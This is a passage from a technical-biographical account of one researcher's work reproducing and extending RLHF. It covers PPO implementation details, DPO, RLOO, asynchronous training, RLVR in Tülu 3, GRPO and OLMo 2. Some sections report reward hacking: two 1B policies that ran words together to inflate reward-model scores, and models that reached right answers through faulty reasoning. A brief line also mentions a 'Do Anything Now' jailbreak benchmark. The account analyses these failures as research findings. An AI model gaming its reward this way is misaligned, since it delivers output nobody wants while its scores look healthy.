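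They used Pythia, a family of open models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran SFT on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries and trained the reward models on 92,858 pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labelers had compared. PPO then ran for 1 million episodes, each with one post and one summary, so the policy was trained on every post between eight and nine times. If a post was longer than 512 tokens, the program removed its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence.

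OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. Huang's group used 0.000003 for all three stages and all three model sizes. They ran everything with four random seeds and published the models and logs, including the failures. In 2023 they had matched OpenAI's learning curves, but this time they checked instead whether the same trends appeared as the models grew. They inferred some of the steps from OpenAI's code and the behavior of its released model.

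### Teaching the model to stop

A language model stops writing when it produces the EOS token, so its training examples must end with that token. If a programmer also uses the EOS token as padding, the SFT loss, which excludes padding, also excludes the real EOS token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang's group added an EOS token to every human summary and again kept the padding token separate. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same fault in TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training language models. Programmers who followed its examples could end up with models that never finished their answers.

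The reward model also depends on the EOS token. It computes a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the EOS token, so the others have no defined meaning. For one summary by a 1B policy, the last five numbers were:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

This summary's score is 0.65. If a length limit had cut it off after "me", a program that read the last available number would have scored it −3.93.

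Huang and colleagues solved this with what they call the "EOS trick". The policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding before scoring the summary. A summary with no EOS token gets a fixed score of −1. This encourages the policy to finish within the limit and ensures that the program never uses a meaningless score. The group suspected that OpenAI had done the same, because summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within the limit and Ziegler and colleagues had used −1 for a missing full stop.

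A score of −1 is a mild penalty. The group shifted each reward model's scores so that the human summaries averaged 0, and finished summaries can score well below −1. In one of the paper's examples, the 6.9B reward model gave an SFT model's summary −3.42, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher. Later methods treat unfinished answers differently. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version of PPO, recommends subtracting a constant from an unfinished answer's score. This always lowers the score, but the original score comes from a token that the reward model never learned to score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a much harsher fixed score of −10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DAPO, a later algorithm, leaves truncated answers out of the loss.

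### Dropout, the value model and whitening

Huang's group turned dropout off in all three stages. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets slightly different probabilities on each pass. With dropout on, PPO's probability ratio would not start at exactly 1, and the KL penalty would contain noise.

They initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had done. A value model with a random output layer gives poor advantage estimates at first, which can push the policy away from what it learned in SFT. The copy is a better starting point but still inaccurate. For the summary in the table, the reward model's output at the first token was −4.87, far below the final score of 0.65.

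The group also tested reward whitening, an optional step from Ziegler and colleagues' code. It rescales the token rewards in a batch to unit variance without moving their mean:

$$r' = \frac{r - m}{s} + m,$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. Models trained with whitening won fewer comparisons with the human summaries, and their own summaries were shorter. At equal length, models with and without whitening did about equally well, so most of the difference came from length.

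The formula may be one reason for the shorter summaries, though the group did not test this. For example, a single 30-token summary with a score of 3 at the last token and no KL penalty has a mean reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Whitening turns each of the 29 zeros into −0.09 and the final 3 into 5.49, so every additional token now adds a small negative reward.

Reward whitening is the only one of the 25 listed details that the group tested by training policies with and without it. The list is therefore good evidence that the whole recipe works, but it does not show which of the other details are necessary.

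### Results by model size

Larger SFT models had higher ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. Larger reward models also predicted the labelers' choices more accurately.

| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 0.627 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 0.37 | 0.726 | 0.767 |

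Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The Reddit test was demanding because its summaries came from 241 pairings of models and other sources, compared with 47 in the training data. The reward models did almost as well on news articles, which were not in their training data.

Accuracy varied widely between batches of labels, with the 1B model scoring 0.508 on one and 0.771 on another. Each label also had a confidence rating from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain why the 6.9B model was most accurate, at 0.795, on labels with that rating. But the results contain no ratings of 5, and accuracy was lowest at 4 and 6 and rose toward both ends of the scale. This pattern would make sense if 1 meant a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other.

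To evaluate the finished models, the group had GPT-3.5 choose between each model's summary and the human one, shown in random order. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. This is good evidence that the pipeline works, but not that it is better than OpenAI's at the same model size, because its models are about two and five times as large.

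PPO models wrote longer summaries than SFT models, and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. Hosseini's analysis therefore compared PPO and SFT at the same ratio of summary length to human summary length. PPO won more often at every ratio, so its advantage was not only due to length. The analysis doesn't establish whether longer summaries are better or GPT-3.5 is biased toward them.

Huang's group reproduced the trend in win rates only as measured by an AI judge, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had used human judges. The percentages also depend heavily on the judge and the setup, so comparisons within one experiment are much safer than comparisons between papers. With GPT-4o mini as judge, Hugging Face reported win rates of 33.0% for a 1B SFT model and 64.7% for a 1B PPO model. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports 48.5% and 57.3% for 2.8B models judged by GPT-4.

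### Over-optimization in the 1B runs

Two of the 1B runs failed, but their reward curves did not show it. Their KL rose to about 50 and 85. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, but their scores rose by more than that, so they ended with higher total rewards than the other runs. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time.

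The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)". The SFT model would almost never write this. A KL of 85 over at most 53 tokens means that the policy gave its chosen tokens, on a geometric average, about five times the probability that the SFT model did. The optimizer raised the reward as intended, but the reward model gave high scores to text that no reader would want.

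The 1B reward model was unreliable from the start. It agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, so some of the drop in win rate may reflect this disagreement. The joined words are clear evidence of over-optimization regardless of which judge is right. Huang's group did not establish why only some seeds failed, or whether a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the failures.

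TRL's documentation advises users to check that the total reward keeps rising. These two runs would have passed that check, but their KL would have shown that something was wrong. In *Lecture 4* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes a gradual rise in KL to between 2 and 5 as healthy and anything above 10 as a warning sign, though he notes that such thresholds vary with the model and task. He also recommends reading sample outputs, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

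### DPO's implicit reward

In DPO, the log-ratio in the loss, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward. A summary gets a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the SFT model. As with any reward, its accuracy is how often it is higher for the summary that the labeler preferred. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs as their reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward models on the validation set at all three sizes and with all four seeds.

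They suggested three possible causes. The reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains the coefficient $\beta$, which they had set to 0.05 to match PPO. A reward model can also change a score substantially by adjusting its last layer, whereas DPO must change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. They did not test these explanations. They also tried only one learning rate and one value of $\beta$, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

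Later work supports the general finding. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the two kinds of reward model fit their training data about equally well, but that DPO's was less accurate on five kinds of unfamiliar data, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes the gap to the DPO model relying more on superficial cues in individual tokens, an explanation closest to the first of Huang's.

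A less accurate implicit reward does not necessarily lead to worse summaries. In the 2.8B experiments of *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, DPO's summaries beat the human ones in 61.2% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 57.3%.

### What "first" covers

Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first open reproduction of the scaling behavior in OpenAI's paper. Weights & Biases had published an earlier open attempt at RLHF on the same task in *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from early 2023. It used trlX, a library from the open-source group CarperAI, to take GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, through SFT, reward modeling and PPO. ROUGE fell after PPO, as OpenAI had also found, and the tutorial left readers to judge the summaries from samples.

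The tutorial covered a single model size and gave no win rates, so Huang's group can claim the first open reproduction showing that ROUGE, reward-model accuracy and win rates improve with model size. Unlike the group's, the tutorial's reward model used the EOS token as padding, and its loss covered every token from the point where the two summaries diverged.

### Reception

Hugging Face adopted the recipe within months. By June 2024, its *PPOv2 Trainer* listed both of Huang's RLHF papers as references, and the current version of TRL's PPO is based on the N+ paper. Huang was one of TRL's developers, so its adoption of the recipe was not an independent endorsement. By July 2026, TRL's PPO trainer was in an experimental module.

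Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give their own list of 11 PPO "tricks" in *OpenRLHF*, which describes a library for training very large models. Wang is an author of both papers, which both recommend reading the reward only at the EOS token and starting the value model from the reward model. But in their own test, Hu and colleagues gave the value model a learning rate 18 times higher than the policy's, and their list includes freezing the policy at first so that the value model can improve. Huang's group trained both at the same rate from the beginning. Neither paper tests the other's choice.

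*Delve into PPO*, a 2023 workshop paper whose abstract closely matches that of the better-known *Secrets of RLHF*, compared parts of PPO and identified limits on the policy's movement as the most important. The failed 1B runs are consistent with that conclusion. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* ranks the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the choice of algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Its experiments varied the data and models but not the implementation details, so its ranking does not show how much those details matter.

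Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* refers readers to the N+ paper for implementation details and gives similar advice about the EOS token. Lambert warns students that the hardest bugs are "silent implementation mistakes", such as placing the reward at the wrong token. With these mistakes, the program keeps running but the model learns the wrong thing.

Researchers have also used the task and the released models to test new algorithms, including RLOO and asynchronous RLHF, which Huang worked on next. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the group's summarization models and calls their implementations "validated and quality-assured". Its PPO runs could collapse at low numerical precision because the value model failed to fit, so it trained PPO at full precision. Huang's group had reported using mixed 16-bit precision but did not test its effect.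 *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new method with TRL's PPO on 1B Pythia models, using 75,000 episodes that take about five hours on four A100 GPUs.

The setup was still in use in 2026. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from 2.8B Pythia models trained on TL;DR and uses the same learning rate and about a million summaries. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), on diagnosing failed reinforcement learning runs, also cites the N+ paper.

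## Mid-2024 to 2026: open training tools and verifiable rewards

After the N+ paper on summarization, Huang worked on building its methods into tools for others to use. His account on PyPI, the public index of Python software, includes TRL. In June 2024, TRL's developers added a trainer for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which they built on the N+ paper's PPO code. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) explains RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues had proposed in *Back to Basics* (2024).

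### RLOO

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. RLOO does without the value model. It samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward $R_i$ with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8. The hree rewards other than the first average 5, so the first answer's advantage is 1 − 5 = −4. The other answers have advantages of −2.67, 1.33 and 5.33. RLOO treats the whole answer as a single action, so every token in it gets the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token.

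Hugging Face reported that RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran twice as fast with 1B models and up to three times as fast with 6.9B models. GPT-4 preferred the 6.9B RLOO model's summaries to the human ones 78.7% of the time with $k=2$. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported 74.2% with $k=2$ and 77.9% with $k=4$, but they used a different setup, so the small difference means little. The 1B RLOO model won 40.1% of comparisons, up from 21.3% after SFT alone.

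TRL's RLOO trainer still uses PPO's loss, justified by the same argument that shows A2C is a special case of PPO. This exposed a rounding problem. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a policy computes slightly different log-probabilities when it generates a text and when it trains on it. The ratio of the two probabilities should be exactly 1 before any update, but in the post's example it ranged from 0.89 to 1.09 across tokens. Clipping removed the gradient for about 3% of the data in PPO, which clips each token separately, and for 20 to 40% in RLOO, which multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in an answer.

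That range is plausible. The ratios in the example have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, their sum over 50 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.36 on the log scale, which would clip roughly 30% of answers. The post's own illustration is misleading because it gets a ratio of 12.19 for one answer by summing over ten tokens on one side and nine on the other. Over the nine tokens they share, the ratio is about 0.98. The post's sample code also adds the KL differences to the reward, repeating the sign error in the 2023 RLHF post.

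### Online or offline

Hugging Face justified the new trainer by citing studies in which online methods beat DPO. Online methods do better, according to *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), because good performance depends on feedback about the model's own outputs. A fixed dataset contains other models' answers, or the model's own earlier ones, and becomes less relevant as the policy changes.

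The main argument for DPO is that it needs less compute, as Zephyr's few hours of training had shown. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), whose team included Huang, compares DPO and PPO directly. The team trained a reward model on a set of preference pairs, ran PPO on the same prompts, and compared the result with DPO on those pairs. PPO scored slightly lower on average. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought that more work could improve PPO.

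In an earlier set of trials, the SFT model averaged 55.7 across benchmarks, the best PPO run 55.5 and ordinary DPO 55.2. Only a variant of DPO that corrects for answer length improved on the SFT model, reaching 57.3. The Tülu team therefore used that variant for preference training and kept PPO for tasks with checkable answers. Online training may still be better with a good reward model and a large budget, but the team could not show a benefit with the resources it had.

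### Training on slightly outdated samples

*Asynchronous RLHF* is an attempt to make online training more efficient. Specialized software generates text much faster than training libraries do. In one test with a 7B model, the generation library vLLM was 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library. But if generation and training take turns on separate GPUs, one group of GPUs is always idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran both at once, so the policy trained on the previous batch while the generator produced the next. Noukhovitch led the project. Huang proposed adapting the design of his earlier game-playing platform, Cleanba. He also wrote key code for the asynchronous training and ran the large-scale experiments.

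The risk is that the policy learns from text that an older version of itself generated. To measure the effect, the group generated $N$ mini-batches with one policy and trained on them in sequence, so the last mini-batch was $N-1$ updates out of date. They used the summarization task, with the largest reward model from the N+ project as the "gold" judge that labeled the training preferences and scored the results.

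PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose from 1 to 64, although 1 and 2 gave similar results. At a given KL, the win rate was about the same for every $N$, so outdated data mainly slowed the policy's progress. Online DPO was affected least and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. It samples two answers from the current policy, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. Fine-tuning on only the better of two samples worked less well, which suggests that the contrast between a good and a bad answer matters. Larger policies were also less affected by outdated data, while larger reward models made no difference.

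In the actual asynchronous runs, the data were only one step old. An 8B chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human answers whether it was trained synchronously or asynchronously, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 1B model reached 52.6% in 129 minutes with asynchronous training and 52.2% in 218 minutes with synchronous training.

The math run took 41% less time, a saving only slightly larger than the chatbot run's 38%. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the math run as 68% faster, which is the increase in speed rather than the reduction in time, and suggest that the method may suit reasoning even better than chat. They conceded that well-optimized synchronous libraries were probably faster than their own setup. The experiments are good evidence that one step of delay does little harm, but weaker evidence of how much time a well-run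 laboratory would save.

Asynchronous training has since become common. One reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that a single very long answer from a reasoning model can hold up the whole batch. Training on older samples remains difficult. *Stable Asynchrony* (Luke Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few answers dominate each update when samples are very old. Its proposed remedy, lowering the learning rate when this happens, kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

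### Verifiable rewards in Tülu 3

By late 2024 Huang was at Ai2, where he was the fourth author of *Tülu 3* and one of its core contributors. Tülu 3 is a complete recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models, published with its data and code. It applies SFT, then DPO, then a final stage that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

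$$R(x,y) = v(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Earlier researchers had trained models this way only on math. The Tülu team used 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from the harder competition set MATH, and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. For GSM8K, the program takes the last number in the answer and compares it with the correct one. For an instruction, it runs a test written for the instruction's constraint.

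The PPO code followed the N+ paper on dropout, whitening and the value model. The N+ paper had started the value model from a reward model without testing that choice. The Tülu team tested it and found that starting from a general reward model gave better GSM8K and average scores than starting from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's score to the verifiable reward lowered GSM8K scores and made results noisier overall.

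The table shows scores before and after RLVR. The 405B average covers fewer benchmarks than the other two.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (constraints) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

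Most of the gains are small. Part of the largest gain, on MATH at 405B, recovers points lost during DPO, which had lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9. The team also chose the final 8B checkpoint for its MATH and IFEval scores, which makes those two gains look larger than they would on a fresh test. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other benchmarks.

Models still over-optimized without a reward model. With a weaker KL penalty, they drifted further from the starting model and their average scores usually fell. The 8B model also became easier to jailbreak, with its score on "Do Anything Now" prompts falling from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. The final 8B run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs (about 520 GPU-hours), and the 405B run took 46 hours on 256 GPUs (about 11,800 GPU-hours).

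### From PPO to GRPO

In February 2025 Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, an 8B model trained on the same RLVR prompts with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like RLOO, it has no value model and compares answers to the same prompt, but it also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}.$$

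For rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the advantages are −1.10, −0.73, 0.37 and 1.46. They are proportional to RLOO's. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, with a different estimate of the KL. If $d$ is the policy's log-probability for a token minus the reference model's, PPO programs usually use $d$ itself, and GRPO uses

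$$k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d.$$

Both have the same average over samples from the policy, but $k_3$ is never negative. In the 2023 example, the comma had $d=-0.33$ and "would" had $d=0.64$, which give $k_3$ values of 0.06 and 0.17. In posts on Bluesky, Huang (2025) reported that $k_3$ was much more stable when the program minimized it directly, and that training blew up when he put it into PPO's reward instead.

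Huang described Tülu 3.1 as considerably better than Tülu 3 on MATH and GSM8K, but added that part of the gain probably came from longer training. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of longer training, he ran PPO and GRPO on the MATH prompts with almost identical settings. GRPO scored higher, while PPO's score stayed close to Tülu 3's. This comparison is better evidence for GRPO than the release itself, though it covers one dataset and Huang did not mention repeating it with other random seeds. He and his colleagues later used GRPO for the 32B version of OLMo 2, Ai2's own family of models.

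### The OLMo 2 retraining

Ai2 accidentally trained instruction-following versions of OLMo 2 with a faulty tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). In January 2025 Huang wrote that there was no easy way around the error. A test had shown a drop of about half a point in average performance, with lower scores on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, so the team decided to retrain the models.

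Huang reported that "running the exact recipe yields worse models for some reason". The 7B model trained without problems, but the first attempt at the 13B model was worse after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The second attempt, with new hyperparameters, did much better on IFEval but was still weak in math. Huang then continued RLVR on GSM8K problems alone, and the team finished with another run on MATH, which produced a good final model.

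Huang concluded that modern language-model training felt "result-reproducible" but not "process-reproducible". The team could reach a good score again, but only by taking different steps, each chosen after looking at the benchmarks. In 2023 he had matched OpenAI's learning curves over ten random seeds, but the OLMo 2 pipeline had three successive stages, each starting from the previous stage's best checkpoint, so an early difference could affect everything after it.

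The episode is weak evidence that identical training gives different results, because the tokenizer had changed. The old settings may have suited the old tokenizer, or the first run may have been lucky. Huang did not establish the cause. Even with its own code, data and logs, the team had to search for new settings, and an outside group with only a published recipe would have had a harder time.

Ai2 made its training process easier to inspect by routinely releasing intermediate RLVR checkpoints as well as final weights, starting with the 32B model in March 2025. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Ai2 called that model the first fully open one to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a suite of popular benchmarks. A 1B model followed in May, also with intermediate RLVR checkpoints.

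Some of the process can be reproduced exactly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the 1B model's later stages from Ai2's published weights and data. The training program shuffles its pretraining text once with a fixed seed, so it reads the text in the same order on any number of GPUs.

### What RLVR improves

One objection to RLVR is that it trains models for the benchmark. The 1B OLMo 2 model beat a Qwen model by almost 26 points on IFEval, but Huang and his colleagues found that it was mainly good at instructions like "write without a comma". Lambert and his colleagues on the Tülu 3 team had built their training instructions from the same taxonomy of constraints that IFEval uses, so some of the improvement came from practicing the kinds of instructions the benchmark tests. But they claimed gains only in the targeted skills, built a separate test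 with other constraints, and showed that average performance did not fall.

A checker can also reward bad reasoning. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models could reach the right answer to true-or-false questions through faulty steps, and they removed many of these questions from their training data. Models are less likely to get numerical answers right by luck, but the checker still doesn't evaluate the steps.

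Other researchers doubt that RLVR adds any ability and think it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 of the 1B model checkpoints that Ai2 released. Between steps 200 and 2,600 of RLVR, the model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

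They also planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, and scores for the other two types were just as flat. A similar classifier distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but it scored hardly better than chance at the reasoning steps.

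Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents errors internally. The flat scores support this for arithmetic in one small model. The coverage result is less informative because the rise was only three problems out of 128. The earliest checkpoint had also been through 200 steps of RLVR, so the comparison cannot show what the model had learned before that. Even if their account is right, RLVR is still useful, because most users ask a question once rather than 256 times.

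### Testing the tricks

Reasoning training soon had its own implementation details, and the advice about them was contradictory. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while a later variant, Dr. GRPO, skips this step. *Tricks or Traps?* tested such choices one at a time. Its corresponding author, Weixun Wang, had worked on the N+ paper. Huang was the eleventh of 16 authors and gave CleanRL as his affiliation.

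Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard math problems, sampling eight answers per prompt. They used both base models, which had only been pretrained, and "aligned" versions with further training.

Dividing by the standard deviation made training less stable on easy data and made little difference on hard data. If four of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1 or −1. If seven are correct, the single wrong answer gets −2.65, so a rare mistake on an easy problem changes the policy more than a mistake on a difficult one. The best compromise was to subtract the average for the prompt but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

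The effect of other tricks depended on the model or the length limit. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% helped aligned models explore, but it did little for base models or even hurt them. With the limit at 20%, clipping often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. Giving every token equal weight in the loss helped base models, but aligned models generally did better when every answer had equal weight. Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less when it was 20,000.

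The group then combined batch-level scaling with equal weight per token, using PPO's ordinary loss and no value model. This simple recipe, which they called Lite PPO, outperformed GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. The evidence covers only math and one model family. The shaded bands on the learning curves show fluctuation within a run, not differences between random seeds, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance. The broader finding that a trick can help one model and hurt another is more secure, and it means that a list of details should also describe the setup in which they worked.

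### From Ai2 to Periodic Labs

Huang also co-wrote *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes Ai2's next generation of models. The released checkpoints have made it possible to do some research on RLVR with very little compute. Bangera and Gupta trained no language models and used about $2\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, which one modern GPU could in theory perform in a few minutes. Producing such checkpoints still takes a laboratory's resources, as the GPU-hours for Tülu 3 show.

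By July 2026, Huang's profile listed Periodic Labs as his employer. The company works on automating research in physics and materials. One of its projects trains agents to help a semiconductor manufacturer interpret experimental data on how its chips shed heat. Periodic Labs' co-founder and co-chief executive, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, appears in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026).
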